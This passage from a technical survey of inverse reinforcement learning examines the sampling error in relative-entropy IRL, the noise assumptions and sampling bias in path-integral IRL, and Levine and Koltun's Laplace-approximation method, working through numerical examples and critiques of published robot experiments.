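The slope of g contains an average over P, and P depends on the unknown transition probabilities in D(τ). Boularias and colleagues estimate this average by importance sampling, which draws samples from one distribution and reweights them to represent another.

They run a sampling policy π, which may or may not be the baseline, and record N trajectories. Each trajectory has probability D(τ)π(τ), where π(τ) is the product of the sampling policy's action probabilities. The importance weight is the ratio of the wanted probability to the actual one:

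P(τ) / [D(τ)π(τ)] = D(τ)U(τ) exp(θ·f(τ)) / [Z(θ) D(τ)π(τ)].

D(τ) appears above and below the line and cancels. What remains, apart from Z, is

w(τ) = [U(τ)/π(τ)] exp(θ·f(τ)),

which the engineer can compute from the recorded actions and features. Z is the same for all trajectories, so dividing by the sum of the weights removes it too. The estimated expected count of feature i is

Σ w(τ) fᵢ(τ) / Σ w(τ),

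with both sums running over the N samples.

Changing θ changes the weights but not the trajectories, so the whole ascent can use one batch of samples. With 1,000 trajectories and 290 features, each step takes well under a million multiplications. By contrast, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm has to find a new optimal policy each time it updates the reward.

If the sampling policy is the baseline, the ratio U/π is 1 and the weight is exp(θ·f(τ)). Otherwise, the ratio is a product with one factor per time step, so small differences compound. A factor of 0.9 at each of 100 steps gives a ratio of less than 0.00003.

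### When one sample carries all the weight

The exponential can make the weights extremely uneven. If the baseline produces four paths with counts of 0, 0, 0 and 5 for a single feature, their weights at θ = 1 are 1, 1, 1 and e⁵ ≈ 148. The fourth path has 98% of the total weight, so the estimated expected count is 4.90.

A standard measure of this problem is the effective sample size,

(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

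which is meant to indicate how many samples drawn directly from P would be equally informative. Here it is 151.4² / 22,029 ≈ 1.04, so the four paths are worth about one.

Whether 4.90 is a good estimate depends on how often the baseline produces a count of 5. Suppose it does so on 5% of runs and otherwise gives a count of 0. The true expected count under P is then 4.43. But 81% of four-path samples contain no path with a count of 5, so they give an estimate of 0. The rest give 4.90 or more. The average estimate over many four-path samples would be about 0.91, far below 4.43, so the estimate is badly biased as well as noisy. According to *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018), this kind of bias typically shrinks in proportion to 1/N, so it is negligible for large samples but can be serious for small ones.

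In the most common case, the effective sample size does not show that the estimate is wrong. Four paths with a count of 0 have equal weights, so the formula returns 4, its highest possible value, even though the estimate is completely wrong. Elvira and colleagues trace the formula to a 1992 technical report by Kong. They criticise it because it depends only on the weights, ignores both the bias and the quantity being estimated, and never falls below 1 even when the true value is close to zero.

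Missing the important paths also disrupts the fitting. If the demonstrated count is 4 and every sampled path has a count of 0, the estimated slope is 4 − ε whatever θ is, so the ascent raises θ without limit if ε is below 4. More generally, no finite weights can fit the demonstrations if the demonstrations' average feature counts lie outside the range that weighted averages of the samples can reach, allowing for the thresholds.

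*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that, under fairly general conditions, the number of samples importance sampling needs is roughly the exponential of the relative entropy between the target and sampling distributions. With far fewer, the estimate of at least some quantity is likely to be wrong. The result covers the version of importance sampling that divides by the sum of the weights.

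When the baseline generates the samples, the method minimises this relative entropy, so of all the distributions that satisfy the constraints, it selects the one that needs the fewest samples by this rule. That number may still be far too large. Suppose the baseline draws each of 100 torques from a bell curve, and the fitted distribution shifts every curve by half a standard deviation. Each shift adds 0.125 to the relative entropy, for a total of 12.5, so the estimate needs about e^12.5, or 270,000, samples. Shifts of a full standard deviation give a total of 50 and require about 5×10²¹ samples.

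A rule based on the average squared weight is stricter still. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that, once the weights are scaled to average 1, a sample much larger than their average square guarantees accuracy. In the half-deviation example, that means well over 7×10¹⁰ trajectories. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) attributes the difference between the rules to rare, very large weights, which dominate an average of squares but have much less influence on an average of logarithms. Under both rules, the required sample size grows exponentially with the gap between the expert's behaviour and the sampler's, and longer tasks usually widen that gap.

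### Guarantees for the demonstrations, but not for the samples

The theory in the 2011 paper deals with a different source of error, the small number of demonstrations. Boularias and colleagues set the thresholds εᵢ with Hoeffding's inequality. If n independent quantities each lie in a range of width B, the inequality states that their average differs from its expected value by ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²/B²). Setting this probability to δ and solving for ε gives

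ε = B √(ln(2/δ) / 2n).

For a feature count, B is the largest possible difference in the feature's value at one step, multiplied by the sum of the discount factors.

The printed formula has −ln(1−δ) where the standard one has ln(2/δ). Boularias and colleagues introduce δ as a "confidence probability", and under that reading the formula is nearly right. For ten demonstrations and 95% confidence, it gives a threshold of 0.39B, slightly below the standard 0.43B because it allows for errors in one direction only. But they then describe δ as an upper bound on the probability of a large error. With that definition, δ = 0.05 gives a threshold of 0.05B, which is more than eight times too small. Hoeffding's inequality then gives no guarantee, because its bound on the probability of failure exceeds 1.

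The correct thresholds are very loose, and each covers only one feature. To cover 290 features at once with a total failure probability of 5%, a standard correction replaces ln(2/δ) with ln(580/δ), which raises the threshold for ten demonstrations to 0.68B. Dexter and colleagues make the same kind of correction in their sampling theorem, where δ is consistently the probability of failure. With thresholds of 0.68B, a model could miss a demonstrated count by two thirds of its possible range and still satisfy the constraint. Boularias and colleagues don't report the thresholds used in their experiments, which were presumably much smaller.

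Boularias and colleagues also bound the loss in return. If every expected feature count under P is within εᵢ of the demonstrated one, P's average return under the weights θ is within Σ εᵢ|θᵢ| of the demonstrations' average return. At the maximum of g the gap is exactly this sum, because the expected count of every feature with a non-zero weight differs from the demonstrated one by εᵢ. They state the bound for the expert's expected return, but the expert's true counts may differ from the demonstrated averages by a further εᵢ, so the bound should then be twice as large. The bound also uses the learned weights, so bounding the loss under the expert's own reward would require the expert's unknown weights instead.

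The bound holds for P, but Boularias and colleagues apply it to a policy extracted from P. When the dynamics are random, there may be no policy that produces P, because the formula changes the probabilities of chance events, as it did for the driver choosing between a main road and a shortcut.

Suppose the main road still always pays 1, but the shortcut now pays 3 or −2 with equal chance. The shortcut then pays 0.5 on average, so a sensible expert always takes the main road, and the demonstrated average is 1. With a uniform baseline, the payoff as the only feature and ε = 0, the method gives θ ≈ 0.08. The fitted distribution takes the shortcut on 49% of trips and still averages 1, because it also raises the odds that the shortcut pays 3 from 50% to 60%. A real driver who took the shortcut on 49% of trips would average only 0.75. The bound allows no loss when ε is zero, so it fails for this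 policy. The learned reward is more useful here than the fitted distribution, because its weight is positive and a planner that knows the true odds and maximises it always chooses the main road.

Neither result covers the error in the sampled gradient. Both assume that the algorithm has found the maximum of g, and the paper doesn't give the number of trajectories needed to get close to it. Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm*, later proved a bound on the number of samples for a different algorithm. That algorithm finds a reward under which the expert is within ε of optimal, using an expected number of samples proportional to 1/ε². The proof assumes that the algorithm can sample the next state from any state and action, which a simulator may allow but a physical robot usually does not.

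### The racetrack and the gridworld

Boularias and colleagues tested the method on three problems, two of which had finitely many states. For these two, they computed the optimal policy for each learned reward using the true dynamics, then measured how much of the expert's reward that policy earned. This kept errors in policy learning out of the comparison.

The racetrack had 5,100 states, each combining a position with one of 25 velocities. The car could accelerate or brake along either axis or do nothing. A change of speed succeeded 90% of the time at low speed but only 20% at high speed. The expert's reward was 5 for reaching the finish line and −1 for leaving the track. The data included ten demonstrations of 40 steps each, and the other trajectories came from a uniformly random policy.

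Relative-entropy IRL learned a reward close to the expert's, and the resulting policy was nearly optimal. A maximum-entropy method that first estimated a model of the dynamics from the same kind of random trajectories also produced a nearly optimal policy. Its task was easy because the experimenters gave it the list of possible next states, so only the success probabilities were unknown. A version of maximum-margin planning that relearned a policy at every step did worse because it needed far more samples. The problem was also easy because relative-entropy IRL had only two weights to find. The reward had three features, but one equaled 1 in every state, so it could not affect the fitted probabilities on trajectories of equal length.

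The methods differed more clearly on the gridworld. It had 50 × 50 cells, moves that succeeded 70% of the time, a reward of 1 in one corner, and a penalty of −1 in about a third of the other cells. Each run started from a random cell. The model-based method never learned a high reward for the goal, and its policies earned an average reward of zero. Boularias and colleagues blame the random starts, which spread the samples over the whole grid and left the learned model inaccurate. Relative-entropy IRL recovered a reward similar to the expert's from ten demonstrations and only ten random trajectories.

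Accurate importance sampling is unlikely to explain this striking result. Ten random walks of 100 steps take 1,000 steps in a grid of 2,500 cells and often revisit cells, so they will usually miss the goal. If the goal had its own feature, as the finish line did on the racetrack, that feature's estimated expected count would then be zero, and its weight would rise simply because the expert reached the goal and the random walks did not. That is enough to find a single goal, but it would not be enough to balance several features that both the expert and the baseline encounter often.

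### Ball-in-a-cup

The third problem was a children's toy in which a ball hangs on a string from the bottom of a cup, and the player jerks the cup upwards to catch the ball. The state was the positions and velocities of the ball and the cup, and the action was the cup's acceleration. Boularias and colleagues left out the model-based methods because no model could describe the dynamics accurately.

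They recorded 17 human movements by motion capture and filtered them to agree with their simulator. Ten recordings, all successful catches, served as demonstrations. The reward had 29 basic features, including positions, velocities, their squares, the distance and angle between ball and cup, and a yes-or-no feature for whether the ball was in the cup. Ten bell-shaped time windows let each feature matter more at some moments than at others, making 290 features in total.

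A search over all policies was infeasible, so each test began from one of the other seven recordings, altered slightly so that the ball missed the cup. A local search then tried to improve the movement under the learned reward. After 1,000 sampled trajectories, the movements caught the ball every time. Maximum-margin planning needed more samples. These results are averages over three runs.

The experiment shows that the learned reward can turn a near miss into a catch. The experiment is weaker evidence that the method recovered the player's reward, which nobody knew. Success meant the ball ending up in the cup, and one of the features recorded that. A hand-written reward using only this feature and the distance to the cup might have done as well, but Boularias and colleagues didn't test one. The starting movements were also close to success, so the results don't show whether the reward could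 guide a search from a poor start. The method later failed in experiments on a PR2, a two-armed research robot.

The accuracy of the sampled gradient is also unclear. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, 1,000 samples are enough only if the relative entropy between the fitted and sampling distributions is below about 7. The paper reports neither this relative entropy nor an effective sample size. It also plots results for 100 samples. Weighted averages of 100 trajectories lie in a subspace of at most 99 dimensions, while the feature space has 290, so exact feature matching is generally impossible. Any usable solution then depends on the thresholds or on stopping the gradient ascent early.

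Boularias and colleagues tested the method on a racetrack, where the car's velocity took a few fixed values, and on ball-in-a-cup, where states and actions were both continuous. Dexter and colleagues wrote that the method was applied to continuous tasks "through discretization", which is true only of the racetrack. In the same sentence they wrote that it maximises relative entropy, but it minimises it. They also wrote that such methods lack any theoretical guarantee. Boularias and colleagues do bound the effect of having few demonstrations, but they give no guarantee for the sampling step, which makes the method usable in continuous spaces.

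## Grids and path integrals: replacing all trajectories by a finite set

The importance weights in relative-entropy IRL correct for the policy that generated the samples. Two other families of methods don't use that correction. Instead, they replace the infinite set of trajectories with a finite one and apply the formulas for finite problems. One family represents the states as a grid or graph, so that dynamic programming can sum over every path through it. The other, path-integral IRL, keeps the states continuous and sums over a few dozen sampled paths. In both, the choice of finite set affects the learned reward.

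### Discretisation error

A grid method computes the probability of each next cell for every cell and action level, then solves the soft Bellman equations on the resulting table. Even when the table fits in memory, its dynamics differ slightly from the real robot's, and part of that difference ends up in the fitted reward.

Suppose a command moves the hand that slides along a rail towards a cup by exactly 1 cm per step, and the cells are 3 cm wide. If the table starts each move from the centre of a cell and rounds the result to the nearest centre, the hand never leaves its first cell. The usual fix is to interpolate, so that the hand jumps to the next cell with probability 1/3 and otherwise stays. This makes the average speed correct, but each step adds a variance of 2 cm². After 30 steps, the hand's position in the table has a standard deviation of 7.7 cm around the point that the real hand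 reaches with certainty.

Halving the cell width reduces that figure to 3.9 cm. For the seven-joint arm, halving it in all 14 state dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 2¹⁴, or 16,384.

An IRL algorithm matches the demonstrated feature counts under the dynamics in the transition table. If the operator's hand always stops within a centimetre of the cup but the table's transitions keep scattering the simulated hand, the fit tends to compensate with a larger weight on distance, which is then too large for the real arm.

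Placing torque levels more densely near zero for precision has the same effect as a baseline policy that favours small torques.

A graph can put its points where the arm is likely to go. Byravan, Monfort and colleagues (2015), in *Graph-Based Inverse Optimal Control for Robot Manipulation*, sampled 210,000 configurations of a seven-joint arm around the straight line from start to goal in joint space, and joined each one to its 15 nearest neighbours. An even grid with that many points would have fewer than six levels per joint. The nodes hold joint angles without velocities, so the graph describes the shape of a movement but not the torques. Byravan and colleagues replaced each demonstration with a nearby path through the graph and fitted the maximum-entropy model to these paths. They then used the learned cost to smooth paths from the graph in the original continuous space.

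One task was to carry a cup upright without passing over a laptop or other electronics. The lowest-cost graph path tilted the cup by 9.9 degrees on average and had 11.1% of its points above electronics, partly because a sparse graph may have no node at which the cup is exactly upright. Smoothing paths sampled from the graph reduced these figures to 5.3 degrees and 1.2%, compared with 7.4 degrees and 2.1% for held-out human demonstrations. Smoothing random starting paths did almost as well, at 5.5 degrees and 3.1%. So the coarse graph was good enough for learning the cost, even though its paths were too rough to execute. Each task needs a new graph, built on the assumption that good movements stay fairly close to a straight line.

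### From motor noise to a distribution over paths

Path-integral IRL starts from a model of how noise enters the system. In 2011, Aghasadeghi and Bretl, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, assumed dynamics of the form

dx/dt = f(x) + G(x)(u + ε).

Here x is the state and u is the list of motor commands. The function f gives the passive dynamics, meaning what the system does without commands, such as an arm swinging under gravity. The matrix G(x) describes how commands affect the state, and ε is Gaussian noise with mean zero and covariance Σ, which acts through the same channels as the commands. The expert minimises the expected value of

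final cost + ∫ [c(x) + ½uᵀRu] dt,

where c is an unknown state cost and the matrix R sets the price of effort. The crucial assumption is

λR⁻¹ = Σ

for some positive constant λ.

This assumption makes the effort penalty proportional to relative entropy. Over a short time Δt, noise alone spreads the effect of one motor in a bell curve of variance ΣΔt, and a command u shifts the centre of that curve by uΔt. The relative entropy between two bell curves with equal variance is the squared shift divided by twice the variance, which here equals u²Δt/(2Σ). The effort penalty is ½Ru²Δt. Since R = λ/Σ, this penalty is λ times the relative entropy.

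Let P₀(τ) be the distribution of paths under the passive dynamics and noise, and let C(τ) be the state cost along a path, including the final cost. The expert then minimises

Σ P(τ)C(τ) + λ Σ P(τ) log [P(τ)/P₀(τ)],

and the same Lagrangian step as before gives

P(τ) = P₀(τ) exp(−C(τ)/λ) / Z.

This is the formula of relative-entropy IRL with the passive dynamics as the baseline. In that method, the fitted distribution could change the probabilities of chance events that no policy controls. Here the commands act wherever the noise does, so a real controller can produce the distribution, and the match becomes exact in the limit of short time steps. Dvijotham and Todorov (2010), in *Inverse Optimal Control with Linearly-Solvable MDPs*, obtained the same formula for problems that penalise the controller directly for relative entropy. They criticise the uniform baseline of the 2008 maximum-entropy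 model as a poor description of physical systems, because a good controller would exploit the natural motion of those systems.

In their setting, the expert's policy uniquely determines the state cost, which avoids the ambiguity of other IRL methods. This is only possible because the analyst has already fixed the control cost.

### What the noise assumption rules out

The condition λR⁻¹ = Σ penalizes commands to noisy motors less than commands to precise ones. Aghasadeghi and Bretl consider this reasonable because a controller needs more authority over the noisier channels. The condition imposes no restriction on a single motor, since λ can be chosen to satisfy it, but with several motors it fixes the ratios between their penalties. If the noise at the shoulder has four times the variance of the noise at the elbow, a unit of squared torque must be penalized a quarter as much at the shoulder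 as at the elbow. The demonstrations cannot change these ratios, so the method cannot learn that an operator is sparing a sore shoulder.

Real machines can easily break the rule. Two equally precise motors may draw very different amounts of power. Noise may also enter where no motor acts, as when a draught moves the hanging ball in ball-in-a-cup, and then no command can oppose it directly. In human movement, the noise in muscle commands grows with their strength, so a fixed Σ is wrong. For a nearly noiseless industrial arm, Σ is close to zero, so either the penalty on effort is almost infinite or λ is close to zero, in which case the model predicts almost no variation between demonstrations.

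### A softmax over sampled paths

To fit the cost, Aghasadeghi and Bretl combine state cost and effort into a single path cost. The effort part measures how far the path departs from the passive dynamics:

S(τ) = C(τ) + ½ Σ ‖Δx/Δt − f(x)‖² Δt,

where the squared length is scaled by the inverse of GR⁻¹Gᵀ and covers only the state variables that the motors drive. They write S as a weighted sum of known features, with weights β. For a set of K paths that includes the demonstrations, the probability of path m is

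P(τₘ) = exp(−S(τₘ)/λ) / Σₖ exp(−S(τₖ)/λ).

This is a softmax, and it needs only K path costs however many joints the arm has. The algorithm is a loop:

1. Choose the β that makes the demonstrations most probable within the current set.
2. Solve the forward problem for that cost.
3. Add the resulting path to the set.
4. Stop when the gap in estimated cost between the demonstration and the cheapest other path changes little. Otherwise return to step 1.

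The added paths expose mistakes in the learned cost. If every sampled path avoids an obstacle, a cost that neglects the obstacle may look fine, but the forward solver will then return a path straight through it. Once that path is in the set, the next fit has to assign it a high cost. This loop closely resembles Abbeel and Ng's. It brings back the repeated forward problem that sampling was supposed to avoid, although solving for a single path takes much less computation than filling in a table of values.

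As in the three-trajectory example, a perfect demonstration can also make the weights grow without limit unless the fit penalises large ones.

### Tests on point masses and robot arms

Aghasadeghi and Bretl's workshop paper tested the loop on a simulated point mass moving in two dimensions from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The unknown part of the cost was a weighted sum of six features, each made of many randomly placed Gaussian bumps. The algorithm was given the features and the weights on effort, final position and final velocity. It also received one optimal trajectory as the demonstration and 50 paths sampled around it. Over roughly 45 rounds, the true cost of the best candidate path came closer to that of the demonstration.

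They call these results preliminary and did not compare their method with others. The test is also easy, because the demonstration was noiseless and the model could represent the true cost. It doesn't test the noise assumption, because the equations of the simulated mass contain no noise and the sampled paths came from random changes to the parameters of a smooth movement generator. Σ therefore described the experimenters' exploration rather than physical noise.

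A fuller version appeared at the robotics conference IROS the same year. In *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025) say that the method rescales the exponent for the whole set of paths as the candidates approach the demonstration, and stops when that scale passes a threshold.

Kalakrishnan, Pastor and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation*, applied path-integral IRL to robot manipulation. Their version assumes only that each demonstration is better than nearby alternatives, and it penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to zero. They used it to learn a cost for choosing among arm postures, since a seven-joint arm can hold a cup in one place with its elbow in many positions. They also learned a cost over whole trajectories, which a motion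 planner used for grasping and manipulation. They report better results than earlier algorithms in high-dimensional problems.

The retest by Mehrdad and colleagues is less favourable. They compared their own method with two older ones: a 2010 version of path-integral IRL, which keeps a fixed set of samples, and the 2011 IROS algorithm. The tests used point masses among obstacles and a simulated Kuka arm with 37 features. Both older methods started with 20 noisy variations on the demonstration. The table gives the true cost of the path that each learned cost produced, divided by the cost of the optimal path.

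| Task | Mehrdad and colleagues' method | 2011 algorithm | 2010 algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass, 1 obstacle | 1.01 | 1.02 | 3.6 |
| Point mass, 4 obstacles | 1.19 | 11.8 (missed target) | 12.5 (missed target) |
| Point mass, 5 obstacles | 1.13 | 1.16 | 12.3 (missed target) |
| Kuka arm, same task | 1.14 | 1.18 | 42.4 (missed target) |
| Kuka arm, goal and obstacles moved | 2.00 | 2.16 | 2.08 (missed target) |

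The 2011 algorithm, which adds optimised paths, mostly did well, while the fixed local samples mostly failed. However, the algorithm's weights can grow too large when a demonstration is perfect, and this caused problems in two tasks. In the four-obstacle task, avoiding obstacles came to outweigh reaching the target. On the Kuka arm, the robot did not move until the experimenters confined all weights to between 0 and 1.

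Mehrdad and colleagues wrote all three implementations, including the one for their own method, though Righetti also co-wrote the 2013 manipulation paper. Their comparison omits that paper's version, which penalizes the weights. They attribute much of their method's advantage to sampling, because its early candidates collide with obstacles, while small variations on a good path rarely do. But in a test with four obstacles, their method failed completely without its extra safeguards, so informative samples alone were not enough.

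### Why dropping the weights can flatten the cost

The softmax gives every sampled path an equal vote apart from its cost. That is correct if the samples are spread evenly over the space of paths. If they come from some other distribution q(τ), the average in the denominator approaches, as K grows,

∫ q(τ) exp(−S(τ)) dτ,

taking λ as 1. The model being fitted is therefore

P(τ) = q(τ) exp(−S(τ)) / Z,

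instead of exp(−S(τ))/Z. Let P_E be the distribution of the expert's paths. A sufficiently flexible cost will fit it exactly by setting

S(τ) = −log P_E(τ) + log q(τ) + constant.

The first term is the correct cost, and the second is an error that more samples do not remove. If q equals P_E, the two terms cancel and the best-fitting cost is constant.

Suppose x is the sideways distance, in centimetres, between the operator's hand and the middle of its usual route, with a standard deviation of 1. The correct cost is 0.5x². The table shows the result of the unweighted fit with unlimited demonstrations and samples.

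| Standard deviation of sampled paths | Learned cost | Standard deviation implied by the learned cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.495x² | 1.01 |
| 2 | 0.375x² | 1.15 |
| 1.1 | 0.087x² | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0 | no limit |
| 0.5 | −1.5x² | no limit |

In the last row, the learned cost rewards the hand for straying. The fitted model still matches the operator in every row because q compensates for the cost. This bias matters when the engineer keeps the cost and discards q, as in relative-entropy IRL with a non-uniform baseline. A graph with more nodes near the straight line has a similar bias because more paths run there.

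A single demonstration, as in the workshop test, has no scatter to match, so the fit is more likely to exaggerate the cost than to flatten it. Flattening is a risk when an engineer fits the sampler to many varied demonstrations, which is otherwise a sensible way to find relevant paths.

In *Guided Cost Learning*, Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016) tested the effect in their own algorithm, which improves its sampler as it learns. They generated 40 demonstrations from four known Gaussian distributions over point-mass trajectories to the origin, each with a different starting point. Without importance weights, the algorithm recovered roughly the right average path but substantially overestimated the variance, an error in the same direction as in the table. The relative entropy between the learned and true distributions, summed over 100 time steps, was 231 with weights based on the true distribution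 of the demonstrations and 273 with estimated weights.

Finn and colleagues conclude that the unweighted estimate is inconsistent, meaning it does not approach the right answer as the number of samples grows. The algebra is stronger evidence for this than the experiment, which didn't vary the number of samples. Even the weighted result had a divergence of 2.3 per time step, the same as for a single Gaussian variable whose mean is off by about two standard deviations.

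In the simulated robot tasks, giving the 2013 path-integral method more samples generally didn't help. A persistent bias could explain this, but more samples generally didn't help relative-entropy IRL either, so poor coverage by a fixed sampler is probably part of the explanation.

### Sampling from the passive dynamics

Path integral theory suggests a way to sample the trajectories. The expert's distribution is P₀(τ) exp(−C(τ)/λ)/Z, so an engineer could run the system with noise but no commands and weight each path by exp(−C(τ)/λ). The paths are then drawn from P₀, which is already a factor in the formula, so the weights need no further correction. If the noise assumption holds, the estimate is consistent.

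When paths are sampled from the passive dynamics, the exponent must contain only the state cost. The effort term in S equals −λ log P₀ up to a constant when G does not vary with the state, so using S with these samples would count P₀ twice. For the hand on the rail, this would amount to assuming half the actual noise variance. Aghasadeghi and Bretl's softmax uses S, which suits evenly spread paths, but they sampled around the demonstration, so their procedure matches neither case.

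Correct passive sampling is usually infeasible, because an arm without commands almost never reaches for a cup. The relative entropy between the expert's paths and the passive ones equals the expert's expected effort cost divided by λ, and by Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule, the number of samples required is roughly the exponential of that relative entropy. Suppose the hand must travel 60 cm in 100 steps, with random motion of 1 cm per step. A steady push of 0.6 cm per step gives a relative entropy of 18, which requires about 66 million paths. With motors twice as precise, so that the random motion is 0.5 cm per step, the relative entropy rises to 72 and the number of paths to about 2×10³¹.

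Sampling near the demonstrations is therefore sensible, provided that the weights are restored. For paths made by adding noise to known motor commands, the weight is the path's probability under the passive dynamics divided by its probability under the commands, times exp(−C(τ)/λ). The workshop test could not have used this correction, because its movement generator, which had 10 adjustable basis functions, produced only smooth paths, and passive noise has essentially no chance of producing these. The alternative is to define the model over the generator's parameters and correct for how the experimenter sampled them.

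Some later methods use path integrals to solve the forward problem instead. *Model predictive path integral control* samples many short command sequences, weights them by cost, and moves the average towards the lower-cost ones. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) runs this controller from states along the demonstrations and adjusts the cost by comparing the resulting states with the expert's. This requires a simulator that can restart from any of those demonstration states. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also generates its samples with this controller, and reports that doing so was more stable and converged faster than using standard reinforcement learning. Both methods sample different paths as they update the cost.

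## Judging a reward by its shape around the demonstration

In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, Levine and Koltun fit the maximum-entropy model without sampling paths or running a forward solver. They do this with the Laplace approximation, which replaces a distribution near a point with a Gaussian fitted to its slope and curvature there. They fit a Gaussian at each demonstration and integrate it instead of the true distribution.

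Linear-quadratic methods learn the entries of a quadratic cost. Levine and Koltun build the reward from general features and use a quadratic only to score each candidate reward. A learned weight on closeness to a box, for example, still applies after someone moves the box.

### The approximate likelihood

The dynamics are deterministic, so the starting state and the list of actions u fix the whole trajectory. Let r(u) be its total reward and d the number of entries in u, which is 200 for a 100-step movement of the two-joint arm. The model's probability density at the demonstrated actions is

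P(u) = exp r(u) / ∫ exp r(v) dv,

where v ranges over all possible action sequences. Let g be the list of slopes of r at the demonstration, one for each action variable, and let H be the matrix of second derivatives there. To second order,

r(v) ≈ r(u) + gᵀ(v − u) + ½(v − u)ᵀH(v − u).

If r curves downwards in every direction, the exponential of this expression is a Gaussian bump with integral

exp[r(u) − ½gᵀH⁻¹g] × (2π)^(d/2) / |−H|^½,

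where |−H| is the determinant of −H. Dividing exp r(u) by this integral cancels r(u), and taking the logarithm gives

L = ½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½log|−H| − (d/2)log 2π.

The slope term, ½gᵀH⁻¹g, is never positive, because H is negative definite. Its size is the extra reward the expert could have gained, under the quadratic approximation, by moving to the top of the nearby peak. The sharpness term, ½log|−H|, is larger when the reward falls steeply in every direction. A reward therefore scores well if the demonstration lies near the top of a sharp peak. A constant reward has no curvature, so the sharpness term sends its score to minus infinity.

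When there are several demonstrations, the algorithm adds up their scores. Each demonstration has its own Gaussian, so routes to the left and right of a box produce separate peaks.

### An example with one action

Suppose the expert chooses a single number u, and the reward is r(u) = −θ(u − 1)²/2. The unknown weight θ measures how much the expert cares about hitting 1. If the demonstrated action is 1.2, then g = −0.2θ and H = −θ, so

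L = −0.02θ + ½log θ − ½log 2π.

The derivative, −0.02 + 1/(2θ), is zero at θ = 25. The score is −0.21 at θ = 5, 0.19 at θ = 25 and −0.62 at θ = 100. With a low weight, the model predicts actions scattered far more widely than the demonstration suggests, while a high weight makes an error of 0.2 very improbable. At θ = 25 the model's standard deviation is 0.2, equal to the expert's error. The approximation is exact here because exp r(u) is itself Gaussian.

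Adding a second peak of the same height and width at u = 11 doubles the true integral, so the density at 1.2 falls from 1.21 to 0.60. The slope and curvature at 1.2 barely change, so the approximation still gives 1.21. *Automatic Laplace Collapsed Sampling* (2026), a statistics paper, likewise warns that the Laplace approximation gets worse for distributions with several peaks, skew or heavy tails.

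Doubling the integral barely affects the best θ, because it lowers the score by about the same amount for every plausible value. The omission matters more when a weight controls the height of the other peak. Let h be the extra reward at 11, and suppose that 15 of 20 demonstrated actions are near 1 and five are near 11. The exact model gives e^h = 5/15, so h ≈ −1.1. Under the approximation, the score is the same for every h, because changing h raises or lowers the whole peak at 11 without changing its slope or curvature. Even if all 20 actions were near 1, the approximation would give no evidence that 1 was better.

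### What local optimality adds and discards

This insensitivity can be useful. Levine and Koltun give the example of a driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route to the destination. A method that assumes global optimality has to explain the route, perhaps by inferring that the driver likes long roads. The local method assumes only that no small change to the driving would have raised the total reward. This weaker assumption may be easier for people to satisfy when they give demonstrations, especially in complicated tasks.

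But if the operator did compare all the alternatives, the local method wastes evidence. An operator who always passes a box on the left probably has a reason not to pass it on the right, but the local method can learn about the right-hand route only through features that also vary along the left-hand one.

The fitted reward can also have a higher peak that no demonstration came near, and an arm that maximised the reward would go there. Aghasadeghi and Bretl's path-integral loop can find such peaks because it solves the forward problem after each fit. An engineer using the local method could solve the forward problem once at the end, but a better path elsewhere would be hard to interpret, because the learned reward might be wrong or the operator might have missed that path.

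*Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization* (2025) uses "local" in a different sense. It divides demonstrations into stretches with separate subgoals and requires the expert's actions to be optimal only in the states visited during each stretch.

### Computing the score

The slowest step is solving for H⁻¹g, which takes time proportional to d³. For 100 steps of a seven-joint arm, d is 700 and d³ is 343 million, which is manageable. A movement ten times as long takes about a thousand times as long to process.

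Levine and Koltun reduce this computation by linearising the dynamics around each demonstration. The matrix H combines the reward's curvature in the actions, its curvature in the states that those actions affect, and the curvature of the dynamics multiplied by the reward's slope in the states. Linearising drops the last term. The remaining terms have a regular structure, so one pass along the trajectory in each direction is enough to solve for H⁻¹g, in time proportional to the trajectory's length. For an arm, the dropped term is not zero, because the effect of a torque on the hand depends on the joint angles, but in their experiments the full calculation gave similar results. Their project page corrects an indexing error in the published formula for how actions affect later states.

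With a linear reward, g and H are both linear in the weights, so L is concave over the region of weights where −H is positive definite, that is, where the reward curves downwards in every direction at every demonstration.

Finding a starting point inside the region can be difficult. If the reward curves upwards in any direction at the demonstration, the Gaussian integral is infinite and the score is meaningless. Ordinary features can easily cause this. For example, a bell-shaped reward centred on the cup curves upwards everywhere beyond one standard deviation from its centre.

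To make −H positive definite for all the demonstrations, Levine and Koltun add a dummy feature that has no slope at the demonstration and a curvature of −1 in every action direction, and double its weight until the condition holds. If the initial reward has a curvature of 3, weights of 1 and 2 are too small, but a weight of 4 brings the curvature to −1. The algorithm then has to remove the dummy feature, because it isn't part of the expert's reward. Removing it too quickly can make H nearly singular, so the algorithm solves a series of problems with a penalty on the dummy weight, and makes the penalty ten times stronger whenever the weight doesn't fall.

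### What the engineer must know

Unlike relative-entropy IRL, the local method needs a model of the dynamics. The model must be differentiable, the dynamics deterministic, and the horizon fixed. *Diversity in Action* (2020) extends the method to two agents whose rewards may depend on each other's actions.

The features must have slopes and curvatures too. Where no formula for these is available, numerical differences are enough, and the algorithm has to compute them only once. A feature that jumps between two values is almost useless. In the ball-in-a-cup task, the feature recording whether the ball was in the cup is flat everywhere except at the moment it switches, so its weight would have no effect on the score.

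### Tests with local and global examples

Levine and Koltun tested the method on a simulated navigation task in which the expert takes continuous steps on a plane. The true reward had a bell-shaped peak in the centre, surrounded by four pits, and a penalty on the squared step size. The algorithms received 25 evenly spaced bell-shaped features and the squared step size. Levine and Koltun compared linear and Gaussian-process versions of the method with maximum-entropy IRL on a grid and with Dvijotham and Todorov's method, which learns a value function instead of a reward. The latter also received the true weight on the step penalty, because it cannot learn rewards that depend on actions.

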